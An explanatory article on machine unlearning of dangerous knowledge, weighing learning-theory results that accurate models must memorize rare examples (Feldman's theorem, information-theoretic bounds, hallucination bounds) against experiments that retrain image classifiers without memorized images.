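# Can dangerous knowledge be unlearned when rare facts must be memorized?

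## Memorizing, knowing and unlearning: the terms of the problem

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove information from a machine learning model after training. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015, and most early work addressed privacy law, under which a person might ask a company to delete data it had already used to train a model. Researchers have since applied unlearning to dangerous knowledge, meaning information that would materially help someone cause mass harm, such as how to make a biological weapon. Their studies use harmless stand-ins because a public test containing dangerous knowledge would spread it.

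Removing dangerous knowledge from a model would leave attackers with less to extract if its other safeguards failed. Anthropic trains its Claude models to refuse harmful requests and screens their inputs and outputs, but it concedes that these measures leave the stored knowledge unchanged, so a determined attacker may still reach it. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers cannot recall such models and that users can remove their safeguards more easily.

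According to a result from learning theory, an accurate model has to memorize individual examples when its data contains many rare cases. If dangerous facts are among those cases, removing them might damage the model or might not work at all. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "memorize", "know" and "unlearn" mean, and researchers use each of these words in more than one sense.

### How a language model stores what it learns

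A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. The model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

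Most of what a model can do comes from pretraining, in which developers run this procedure on a huge and varied body of text for weeks or months. They clean and select the text before pretraining, and removing everything on a particular topic at that stage is called data filtering. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller dataset, such as questions paired with good answers.

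*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes training as lossy compression, in which the weights keep some of the information in the data and discard the rest. It also summarizes earlier findings on how a model recalls a fact about a person. An early layer combines the tokens of the name into a single internal representation. Later layers use that representation roughly like a database key to retrieve the attributes associated with the name. A final step selects the attribute that the sentence calls for, such as the birthplace.

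Unlike a database, a language model doesn't store each fact in a separate entry that can be changed or deleted, because facts share weights. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new people, the new facts quickly corrupted the ones it had already learned.

How often a fact appears also affects how long it takes to learn. In the same experiments, which used invented biographies, the model first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Its performance then stalled for a long time before it began to recall facts about individual people correctly. When some people appeared more often than others, the rarest ones determined how long this last phase took.

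Real data contain many such rare cases. A long tail is the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a large share of the data. The standard model of a long tail is the Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds, the top 100 account for about 45% of all cases. The other 49,900 make up the remaining 55%, though each accounts for less than 0.1%.

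*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), the source of the theoretical result, divides data into subpopulations, which are groups of similar examples, such as images of one bird species from one angle. A singleton is the only example of its subpopulation in the training data. For language models, the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) includes rare entities, niche expertise and little-documented history in the long tail, and reports that models retain such knowledge less reliably than common facts.

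### A score for memorization

Feldman also supplied the definition of memorization on which the theory rests. It compares two situations, one in which a training example x was in the data and one in which it was not:

mem(x) = Pr[right on x when trained with x] − Pr[right on x when trained without x]

The probabilities are there because training involves chance. Two runs on identical data start from different random weights and go through the examples in different orders, so they produce slightly different models.

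Suppose a collection of labelled photographs contains one picture of a kakapo, a flightless parrot from New Zealand. We train 100 models on the whole collection and another 100 on the collection without that picture. If 95 models in the first group and 10 in the second label the picture correctly, the memorization score is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. The table compares this case with three others, and the numbers in all four are invented.

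| Training example | Right when trained with it | Right when trained without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only kakapo picture | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| One of 3,000 pigeon pictures | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| One of two identical kakapo pictures | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| A cat with the wrong label "chair" | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The pigeon scores low because the model can learn the same thing from the other 2,999 pictures. The duplicated kakapo scores low because the model can still learn from one copy when the other is removed. A low score therefore means only that the model did not depend on that one record, and the model may still know the example.

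Because "right" means giving the label in the data, the mislabelled cat scores as high as the lone kakapo, although learning it helps nobody. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in their survey *SoK*, stress that during training a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable from a useful example of a rare kind. They also warn against equating memorization with overfitting, which is when further training makes a model worse on new data. Memorizing an odd example can make a model better on new data if more of the same kind turn up later.

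Language models produce text rather than labels, so researchers adapt the score. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates one version, in which researchers train many models on random subsets of the data. A passage's score is the average accuracy on that passage among models trained with it, minus the average among models trained without it.

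### Fitting, reciting and knowing

The score measures one kind of memorization, which is fitting an example that a model would not have predicted from the rest of the data. In everyday talk about chatbots, the word more often means reciting a training text word for word. A model may also know a fact, in the sense that it answers correctly however the question is worded. For Zucchet and colleagues, remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" is memorization, while knowledge is having the fact apart from any particular sentence. They tested for knowledge with biographies that described each person in wording the models had not seen used for that person.

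A model may have a high memorization score for a rare label it has fit and still recite nothing, as with the kakapo. It may also recite text it never trained on, if the text is predictable enough. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) measured this with Python functions. A model that had trained on the functions completed 1.6% of them nearly word for word, but a reference model that had not trained on them completed 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions met the stricter test, in which the trained model reproduced the function and the reference model did not. A model can also recite a passage with a low memorization score if the training data repeat it many times. According to the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), word-for-word recall often arises from such passages, and removing one copy changes little.

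Reciting a fact doesn't guarantee knowing it, either. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) invented 100 events and wrote them up both as structured lists of facts and as documents in five styles, including news articles and blog posts. They then fine-tuned language models on one form or the other and gave them multiple-choice questions about the events. The models learned the fact lists almost perfectly, yet training on the lists improved their answers less than training on the varied documents did.

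The comparison is imperfect because there were far fewer lists than documents, so the models went over each list many more times. Scores also rose on questions about events that the researchers had held out of training, so part of the gain came from familiarity with the style of the invented material. Still, the models could recall a text almost perfectly and yet use its content poorly.

For dangerous knowledge, the sense that matters is knowing. Someone planning an attack doesn't need the original wording, and a model that has stopped reciting a protocol may still explain it. The theoretical result is about fitting, so an argument that applies it to dangerous knowledge must also connect fitting to knowing.

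### Untraining and unlearning

The word "unlearning" is similarly ambiguous. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that it covers two problems with different goals. Both begin with a forget set, the examples specified for removal.

The goal of untraining is to get the model that training without the listed examples would have produced. The rest of the training data is called the retain set, and the obvious method is to train again from scratch on it. That takes a lot of compute for a large model, so researchers look for ways to change the existing weights that take less compute and produce nearly the same model. Because training is random, the two methods have to be compared by the distributions of models they produce. One standard definition requires that, for any set of possible weights, the probability that untraining produces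 weights in that set is at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus δ, and vice versa. Here ε and δ are small numbers that set how closely the distributions must match.

Unlearning aims to produce the model that would have resulted if the training data had contained nothing on the topic. The forget set is only a sample of that topic, so the removal has to generalize from it to the rest, much as ordinary learning generalizes from training examples to new ones.

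Suppose the training data include 400 documents about the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, and someone lists ten of them for removal. A model retrained without the ten answers questions about Krakatoa as well as before, because the other 390 still give the date, the place and the tsunami. Untraining only has to match that retrained model, so an algorithm that left the original model unchanged would come very close to a perfect result. Unlearning Krakatoa means matching a model trained on none of the 400. Now suppose that one of the ten contains the only mention of a certain lighthouse keeper. Retraining loses his name, because no other document supplies it, and successful untraining must lose it too. The memorization score is near zero for a document that repeats what hundreds of others contain, and high for the one that mentions the lighthouse keeper.

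Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the same point with a drawing of circles and stars. The forget set holds two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still gets the circles right because many other circles remain in the training data, but it gets the star wrong. The two goals coincide when the forget set includes every instance of the topic.

The distinction also affects how to test a method. A common test for untraining is whether an attacker can tell that the listed records were once in the training data. A model could pass that test and still answer every question about Krakatoa. For dangerous knowledge, where nobody can list every relevant passage, the goal is unlearning.

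In practice researchers seldom have the ideal model to compare with, and often they cannot even inspect the original training data. What they do instead is fine-tune with two aims at once. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, write the usual recipe as a sum:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss falls as it gets better on the retain set. The retain set here is a chosen body of text on which performance should stay the same, not all the remaining training data. The number α sets the weight of the retain loss.

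The definition of unlearning has acknowledged limits. It requires a topic with reasonably clear boundaries, so that "every training example about it" refers to a definite set. A general ability such as detecting edges in images may come from so many different examples that there is no natural set to remove. Matching the ideal model also guarantees only that nothing remains from having trained on the topic, not that the model is ignorant of it. A model that never saw any text about Krakatoa may still work out from general geology that the collapse of a volcanic island can cause a tsunami.

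### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the apparent conflict looks like this:

1. An accurate model must memorize rare examples.
2. Dangerous knowledge consists of rare facts.
3. Removing dangerous knowledge therefore costs accuracy.

Each line is open to question.

Premise 1 summarizes Feldman's theorem and holds only under certain conditions, the most important being that the model cannot predict the rare case from the rest of the data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) borrows a relevant distinction from Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala. The year *The Shining* came out is an arbitrary fact, which a model can learn only if it is given that fact. That 2.345754 is less than 8.754 is a systematic fact, which a model can work out without memorizing it if it has learned how decimals work. The premise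 is strong for arbitrary facts and weak for systematic ones.

Much of science may lie in between, with data that make a conclusion likely without settling it. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained language models on data about materials and gene regulation, and varied the share of facts that appeared exactly once. Models trained on a larger share of these facts correctly proposed more results that came after their training data. This suggests that one-off facts can help a model reach conclusions beyond those facts, which lends some support to the premise. But the experiment varied the make-up of a whole training set rather than removing a chosen subject and looking for damage elsewhere.

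Premise 2 is an empirical claim about what dangerous knowledge is like, and part of it looks false. Researchers usually test with proxy knowledge, which is harmless but related material such as dual-use virology. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the most widely used set of such questions, describes the material on building an agent as mainly knowledge that a low-skilled person can readily find through routine online sources. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reprints some of the benchmark's questions. Some of these are quite general, such as one on the difficulties of working with the genetics of large viruses, while others are about particular findings on a single strain. The proxies thus range from textbook material to the specialist literature, but as proxies they cannot show how rare the truly dangerous details are.

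If some of the knowledge is common, no single document is indispensable for learning it, so the theorem barely applies to it, but it may be harder to remove. Krishnan and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as others, and then tried to remove facts about the people in them. With two of the three methods, the models retained more of the frequent biographies. In one typical case, the model scored about 20 points higher at completing the frequent biographies than the rare ones after the same treatment.

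The premise also assumes that the danger lies in individual facts. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, distinguish knowledge, which can be a single fact, from capability, which comes from combining many facts. A model might assemble a harmful procedure from common, individually harmless facts about chemistry, in which case there may be no rare fact to remove.

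The conclusion in line 3 doesn't specify which questions the model would answer less accurately. If they are questions about the dangerous topic, the loss is the purpose of unlearning, and it would barely change overall accuracy. Suppose one question in a thousand concerns the topic, and removal takes the model from 80% right on those questions to 25%, the level of guessing among four options. Overall accuracy then falls by about 0.06 percentage points. Feldman's argument predicts this kind of loss, since a model that fails to memorize the only example of a subpopulation does worse on that subpopulation. A loss on other subjects, such as medicine or vaccine research, would be worrying, but the theorem by itself does not predict one.

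Overlap could still cause such a loss. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) notes that hazardous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), when a method changes weights that serve both, the change spreads and weakens harmless scientific competence. Both papers make these points to motivate their own methods. Neither point concerns rarity, since two common subjects can overlap and a rare fact, like the lighthouse keeper's name, can overlap with nothing else. Barez and colleagues add that a model stripped of detailed knowledge of security flaws might also fail to notice such flaws in code it is supposed to protect.

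## Proofs that accurate learning requires memorizing rare examples

The idea that accurate models must memorize rare examples comes from a theorem about a deliberately simple learning problem. Feldman proved it to explain why image and text classifiers typically fit 95–100% of their training labels, including wrong ones, even when they get only 50–80% of new cases right. Standard theory held that a good algorithm should avoid such fitting. Feldman showed that an algorithm that avoids it loses accuracy when data have a long tail, and derived a formula for how much. The same formula gives a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by dropping a few chosen facts, which is closer to what unlearning does.

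### A world of unrelated kinds

The basic version of the model has N kinds of thing, each with one correct label. Each kind is a single point without features, so no kind resembles another. An algorithm receives n randomly sampled, labelled examples and must then label new samples from the same source.

The algorithm isn't given the label or the frequency of each kind in advance. The interesting case is when it can't predict the label of a kind it hasn't seen. It may be given the general shape of the frequency distribution, such as a few common kinds and a great many rare ones, but not which kinds are common. To model this, Feldman picks each kind's frequency at random from a list, called the prior, and then rescales the frequencies so that they add up to 1.

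The best possible algorithm in this setting stores the label of every kind it has seen and makes the likeliest guess about the rest. Write opt for its expected error rate. For singletons, the theorem states that every algorithm satisfies

expected error ≥ opt + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons it gets wrong)

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a kind, and E is the average over the frequencies a kind might have. A kind with frequency α appears exactly once among n examples with probability nα(1 − α)^(n−1). The fraction averages α using these probabilities as weights (the n cancels), so τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind seen exactly once.

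The proof mostly consists of adding up expected errors. A model with the wrong label for a kind makes an error every time that kind comes up, so the mistake adds the kind's frequency to the model's error rate. That frequency is unknown, but its expected value after one sighting is τ₁. Knowing the label doesn't change this expectation, because the proof assumes that labels and frequencies are independent. Summing τ₁ over the mislabeled kinds seen once gives the bound. The full theorem adds similar terms for kinds seen two, three or more times, each with its own τ.

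Fitting a singleton also requires memorizing it if the rest of the data doesn't reveal its label. An algorithm can then get the label right reliably only by depending on that example, and the memorization score measures this dependence.

Feldman also allows for wrong labels in the data. Fitting a singleton is still the best policy as long as its given label is more likely to be correct than any other. The error added by not fitting it scales with that margin. If a random label replaces the true one in 20% of cases, not fitting singletons still adds at least 80% as much error as it would if all labels were correct. An accurate algorithm will therefore memorize some incorrect labels.

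### Why outliers get memorized too

Feldman illustrates the difficulty with an example in which half of all cases come from kinds with frequency 1/n and half from much rarer kinds with frequency 1/n². If n is 1,000, there are 500 kinds that each account for one case in a thousand, and 500,000 that each account for one in a million. A training set of 1,000 examples will then contain about 184 singletons from the more common kinds and about 500 from the rarer ones.

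The 184 examples are worth storing because their kinds will keep appearing. The 500 are outliers whose kinds will almost never recur, so storing them gains almost nothing. But all 684 have appeared exactly once, and nothing else in the data distinguishes the two groups. The average frequency of their kinds is about 0.27/n. A model that gets 500 singletons wrong, half of its training set, therefore loses about 13 percentage points of accuracy, matching the figure in Feldman's paper.

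If the algorithm were given the true frequencies, it could skip all 500 outliers and lose about 0.05 percentage points of accuracy in total. Accuracy requires memorizing outliers only because the algorithm can't distinguish them from the useful singletons.

In the theorem, the error added by skipping the singletons also depends on how much of the distribution's weight is on kinds with frequencies near 1/n. If there are no such kinds, skipping the singletons adds almost no error, however many singletons there are. The added error can be large for long-tailed distributions such as the Zipf distribution, because they put a good deal of their weight near 1/n.

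Real data may offer more clues than Feldman's featureless points about which rare examples are valid. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) complain that current frameworks lump valid but unusual examples together with noise. One proposed test they describe compares separately trained models, which should agree more on valid rare examples than on outliers. If such tests work well, an algorithm could stay accurate while memorizing less than the theorem suggests.

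### The price of refusing to memorize

Feldman's main numerical example is a Zipf distribution with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples. Here τ₁ is about 0.47/n, so each singleton the model gets wrong lowers accuracy by a little under a thousandth of a percentage point. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are singletons. Getting all of them wrong would lower accuracy by 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points.

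The paper reports 7% for a problem with ten equally common labels. The gap between 8% and 7% probably reflects lucky guesses, since a model that guesses among ten labels gets a tenth of the singletons right, and 0.9 × 8% is about 7%. With two labels, guesses are right half the time, and the paper's figure is 4%. For comparison, even the best algorithm gets about 15% of new cases wrong in the ten-label problem, because they are of kinds it has never seen.

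This loss is spread unevenly across singletons. In the same Zipf distribution, roughly one singleton in nine belongs to a kind with a true frequency above 1/n, and these singletons account for about 40% of the total loss.

The error added by limiting memorization also depends on the amount of training data. Feldman works through a smaller problem with 5,000 kinds and ten labels, and caps every memorization score at 0.5. The cap adds about 3.5 percentage points of error with 10,000 training examples, but only about 1.5 with 50,000, because fewer of the kinds appear only once.

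### The price of dropping chosen facts

All of these figures are for an algorithm that holds back from memorizing in general, as training with differential privacy (a mathematical limit on the influence of any single record) does. Someone removing dangerous knowledge wants to drop a few chosen facts and keep the rest. Suppose that a developer drops 100 singletons from the Zipf example. The expected cost is

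100 × 0.47 / 50,000 = 0.00094

or about 0.09 percentage points. A model that was right 85% of the time would be right about 84.9% of the time.

Feldman doesn't discuss unlearning, so this is an inference from the theorem. The algorithm has to memorize outliers because it can't distinguish the examples seen only once that will matter from those that won't. A developer who removes a topic has already decided which facts to give up and accepts wrong answers about them, so this reason for memorizing doesn't apply to those facts.

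The damage should also be limited to the kinds the developer targets. In the proof, the expected error is an exact sum with one term for each kind, so changing the model's answer for one kind changes only that term. For example, a model that has lost the label for the kakapo can still label pigeons correctly.

The figure of 0.47/n is an average, and the 100 chosen facts could be more common than most singletons. If each had a true frequency of 2/n, the added error would rise to 0.4 percentage points, but all of it would still be on questions about those 100 kinds. A more serious concern is that the calculation assumes someone can change one answer at a time. That may be hard in a neural network, where facts share weights, and the theorem doesn't cover this issue.

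The separation between kinds also depends on their having nothing in common. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies a model in which examples share parts. Each example combines a few features from a very large set of mostly rare ones, and the correct output is a weighted sum of those features. The paper proves that an algorithm that fits its training data as closely as possible can learn the weights of many features that appear only once in training, and can then predict the output for combinations of them that never occurred together.

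They found something similar in small neural networks. The networks had to add up the values of three images, some of which showed characters that appeared exactly once in the training data. Networks that processed each image separately before combining the results could handle two of these rare characters together, provided they had memorized the training examples. Networks did much worse when a strong penalty on large weights kept them from memorizing.

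If knowledge works like this, losing one rare fact affects every question that combines it with something else. Removing a detail about a viral protein could spoil an answer about a vaccine that targets the protein. This loss is wider than in Feldman's model, but it still affects only questions that depend on the removed fact. In Zhou and colleagues' linear model, for example, setting one feature's weight to zero changes the output only for inputs that contain that feature.

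### From single points to groups of similar examples

So far, each kind has been a single point that can recur exactly. Photographs and sentences seldom do, so, as Feldman notes, one could alter any algorithm to mislabel its own training examples with practically no effect on its accuracy on new data. The theorem therefore applies to real data only if there is a link between a training example and the rest of its subpopulation.

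Feldman calls this link coupling and measures it with a number λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, the model's predictions for a random member of the subpopulation follow the same distribution as its predictions for the training example. If λ is lower, the two distributions can differ by up to 1 − λ. Getting a singleton wrong then adds λ₁ × τ₁ to the model's error instead of τ₁.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, has perfect coupling when subpopulations form tight, well-separated clusters. Feldman proves that some linear classifiers have strong coupling too. Neural networks share some properties with both, so by analogy they probably behave similarly.

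Suppose a removal method makes a model fail on the exact passages in the forget set but leaves its answers to paraphrased questions intact. The model's failure on those passages is only weakly coupled to its behaviour on the rest of the subject, so the method barely reduces accuracy, but it also removes almost none of the knowledge. A small loss of accuracy on the topic can therefore mean that the knowledge is still there.

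Repeated facts cost more to lose. If a kind has turned up ℓ times, the relevant quantity is τ_ℓ, its expected frequency after ℓ sightings:

τ_ℓ = E[α^(ℓ+1)(1 − α)^(n−ℓ)] / E[α^ℓ(1 − α)^(n−ℓ)]

More sightings of a kind are evidence that it is more common. In the Zipf example, τ rises from 0.47/n for one sighting to about 1.1/n for two, 2/n for three, and 9/n for ten. Losing a kind seen ten times therefore reduces accuracy roughly 19 times as much as losing one seen once. Dropping 100 kinds seen ten times each would reduce accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points.

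Some of the proxy knowledge in unlearning tests is textbook material. By Feldman's formula, losing a textbook fact increases a model's error more than losing an obscure detail, because people ask about the textbook fact more often. The larger increase has little to do with memorization, since each of ten similar examples has a memorization score near zero.

### When accuracy requires storing irrelevant details

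A model could satisfy Feldman's theorem by storing one label for each rare kind of example, which takes very little space. Language models sometimes retain far more, such as phone numbers and addresses. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks in which every accurate algorithm must store this kind of detail.

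In one task, every example is a string of d zeros and ones that belongs to one of many clusters. Each cluster has fixed values at a small number of positions, and coin flips determine the rest. An algorithm sees a single string from a cluster and must later recognize new strings from that cluster. With 10,000 positions and about a thousand clusters, only a few hundred positions would be fixed in each cluster. The algorithm can't tell which ones from a single string, so it has to store a sizable share of the string, most of it noise.

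Another task imitates language modelling. Each subpopulation has a hidden reference string of random bits. A training example is the beginning of that string, cut off at a random point and with some bits flipped, and its label is the next bit. A test example can end at any point in the string, and the algorithm must predict the next bit. It therefore has to store all the bits it saw, including the flipped ones, which it can't recognize as errors.

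To measure the storage, Brown and colleagues use a quantity from information theory:

I(X; M | P) = H(X | P) − H(X | M, P)

X is the training data, M is the finished model, P is the true distribution that produced the data, and H is uncertainty in bits. The formula measures how much an observer who knows P but hasn't seen the training data would learn about that data by inspecting the model. General knowledge about the task doesn't count, because the observer already has it.

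For both tasks, any algorithm with close to the best possible accuracy must store an amount of information of order nd, where n is the number of examples, which is a fixed fraction of all the information in the data. The result is stronger for the language-like task, where the model must contain nearly all the information in its singletons as its error approaches the optimum. Brown and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, including neural networks, on artificial data from the cluster task. An attacker who could only query a trained classifier recovered over 97% of the singletons' bits on average.

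These proofs depend on examples being scarce relative to the number of subpopulations. With N equally common subpopulations and N examples, about 37% of the subpopulations supply exactly one example. Once the number of examples reaches the order of N log N, probably none do. The proofs also treat subpopulations as independent, which Brown and colleagues call "a significant simplification for a model of natural language or images." They expect weaker versions to hold without that assumption but don't prove them.

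As in Feldman's theorem, the algorithm must store information about its sample because it doesn't know the true distribution. If it did, it could write down the best classifier and store nothing about the sample. The proof doesn't imply that deleting chosen information would greatly reduce overall accuracy. In the language-like task, each reference string is unrelated to the others, so a model that discarded everything about one of them would lose accuracy only on that one.

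The result may still make thorough deletion harder. If a model has seen only one description of a procedure, it may have stored much of that description, including incidental details. A developer who builds a forget set from the facts that seem important could leave some of those details in the model.

### How repetition reduces memorization

Brown and colleagues' strongest results apply to subpopulations with a single example. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) studies how memorization changes as the number of examples grows. In its basic problem, a model is given k examples from a cluster and must decide whether a point comes from that cluster or from a general background. Feldman and colleagues measure "excess" memorization, the information about the particular examples beyond what the model has learned about the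 cluster itself.

The proof compares how much information a model can give about a new point from the cluster with how much it must contain about the training examples. Two examples from a cluster are only weakly related, so most of the information in one is useless for recognizing the other. The model therefore has to contain many bits about the training examples to provide even one useful bit about the new point. With more training examples, the data as a whole are more closely related to the new point, and the model needs fewer bits.

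The amount of memorization needed depends on the shape of the cluster. For Gaussian clusters (bell curves in d dimensions), it is of order d/k, where k is the number of examples from the cluster. An algorithm can come close to this minimum by averaging the k examples and storing only about d/k coordinates of the average. Averaging cancels some of the noise, so fewer coordinates are enough to recognize the cluster.

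For the cluster task that Brown and colleagues introduced, the required memorization falls much faster, in proportion to d/2^(2k). Each new example helps reveal which positions are irrelevant, because random positions soon differ between examples while fixed ones always match. In a third problem, with noisy binary strings, the required memorization falls like d/k at first and drops to almost nothing once there are somewhat more than √d examples.

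The table compares these rates with the growing error caused by losing a kind in Feldman's Zipf example. The memorization figures are relative to the one-example case and ignore constant and logarithmic factors.

| Examples of the kind | Expected cost of losing it (Zipf example) | Memorization needed, Gaussian clusters | Memorization needed, Brown and colleagues' clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47/n | 1 | 1 |
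| 2 | 1.1/n | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 2.0/n | 1/3 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 3.0/n | 1/4 | 1/64 |

With more examples, the model learns the cluster better and depends less on any one example, as with the 400 documents about Krakatoa. The columns fall because of this lower dependence, not because the model has lost knowledge.

Feldman and colleagues connect their clusters to language models. A language model classifies each context by predicting the next token, and it represents similar contexts as nearby points, so its data look something like a long-tailed mixture of clusters. They also extend the lower bound to such mixtures, in which clusters with fewer examples contribute more memorization. The link to real language models is still an analogy, and nobody has measured what d or k would be for a fact about virology.

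Whether accurate learning requires memorization also depends on the problem and on how memorization is defined. Earlier work had shown that in some convex optimization problems, an adversary who sees an accurate algorithm's output can pick out most of the training examples from a longer list. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) shows that randomly projecting the problem into fewer dimensions and rounding the result yields another algorithm that performs comparably on new data but no longer lets an adversary identify the training examples this way. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) reviews this literature and concludes that memorization is "highly notion- and representation-dependent." The lower bounds of Feldman and of Brown and colleagues still hold for the problems they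 describe, but they do not establish that accurate models must always retain their training data.

### Facts seen once, and the option of not answering

The theorems above count an answer as right or wrong. A language model can also decline to answer, which matters for removal because a model that has lost a fact might invent an answer instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse invented answers about arbitrary facts like birthdays. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions.

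They define the singleton rate, sr, as the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. They then prove that, with probability at least 99%, a model trained on n examples has an error rate of at least

sr − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ

where w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated, which roughly means that its probabilities match actual frequencies. The standard pretraining objective tends to keep δ small.

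Suppose that 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once. Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, so the second term is about half a percentage point. With a hundred million examples, the third term is about 1.5 points, and a well-calibrated model must get at least 18% of its answers wrong. With a million examples, the third term grows to almost 12 points, so the guarantee is much weaker.

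The errors in this result come from facts the model never saw, so it doesn't prove that models can't learn facts they see once. The singleton rate matters because of a finding due to Alan Turing: the share of a sample made up of items that appear only once estimates the share of new cases that will be of kinds missing from the sample. In Feldman's Zipf example, singletons make up about 17% of the training data, and kinds absent from the data make up about 17% of new cases. The earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) adds that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once.

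A model that has completely lost a fact is in much the same position as one that never saw it. If it behaves like a calibrated base model, it will guess. But Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucinations are inevitable only for such models. A system that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, although it would not be calibrated. After pretraining, developers can likewise train a model to abstain, so removing facts need not lead it to make up false ones.

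Abstaining doesn't restore the lost accuracy, because a test that counts correct answers gives no credit for "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. Abstaining can even make the measured loss of accuracy look worse. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that guesses about a removed topic scores around 25% on those questions, while a model that abstains scores zero.

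Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold, t. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so random guesses among four options would lose an average of 6.5 points per question. The model that abstained on the removed topic would score much higher than one that guessed.

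## Experiments that remove memorized examples or the weights that hold them

Feldman's theorem describes an idealized learner, so only experiments can show whether real neural networks also depend on memorized examples, and what else the networks lose without them. Some researchers have retrained models without selected examples or penalized memorization during training, while others have deleted part of a trained model.

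### Retraining without memorized images

Directly measuring the memorization score of every image in a set of 50,000 would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) found a way to estimate all the scores at once, which made the first real test of the theory possible.

They trained 4,000 image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 on ImageNet, a much larger set in 1,000 classes. Each model trained on a random 70% of the images in its set, so about 30% of the models trained without a given image. Those models served as the comparison group for that image's score.

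The estimate differs a little from Feldman's original score because each model is missing other images too. In the earlier invented example with two identical kakapo pictures, when one is absent, the other is also absent about 30% of the time, so the estimated score is about 0.26 rather than 0.01.

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Models trained without them lost about 3.4 percentage points of test accuracy, compared with about 2.6 for models trained without the same number of randomly chosen images. This modest gap understates the value of the useful memorized images, because some of the high-scoring images were outliers or mislabeled, and a random 32% of the data also includes about a third of the high-scoring images.

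The same models also showed how much each training image helped with each test image. Researchers now call this quantity cross-influence, a name that Triantafillou and colleagues credit to a 2025 paper by Kulynych and others. For a training example x and a different example z, it is

xinf(x, z) = Pr[right on z when trained with x] − Pr[right on z when trained without x]

The formula is the same as for the memorization score, except that it tests the model on z instead of on x.

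If the theory is right, many memorized images should have high cross-influence on a few test images of the same rare kind. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and a cross-influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet, but only 35 in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variety.

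The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended this strongly on only one training image. In most pairs, the two images looked alike. When the cross-influence was above 0.4, they were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together, an accident of how people assembled the datasets. But more than 80% of the pairs were below that level, and in most of those the images were similar without coming from the same set of photographs.

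Feldman and Zhang then retrained on CIFAR-100 without any of the training images in these pairs. There were at most 1,015 of them, or about 2% of the training data. Over 100 runs, average accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 paired test images, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Since those images make up 8.88% of the test set, they account for

0.0888 × (72.14 − 45.38) ≈ 2.38 points

of the total loss of 2.54. The remaining 0.16 points, spread over the other 9,112 images, are within the range of random variation.

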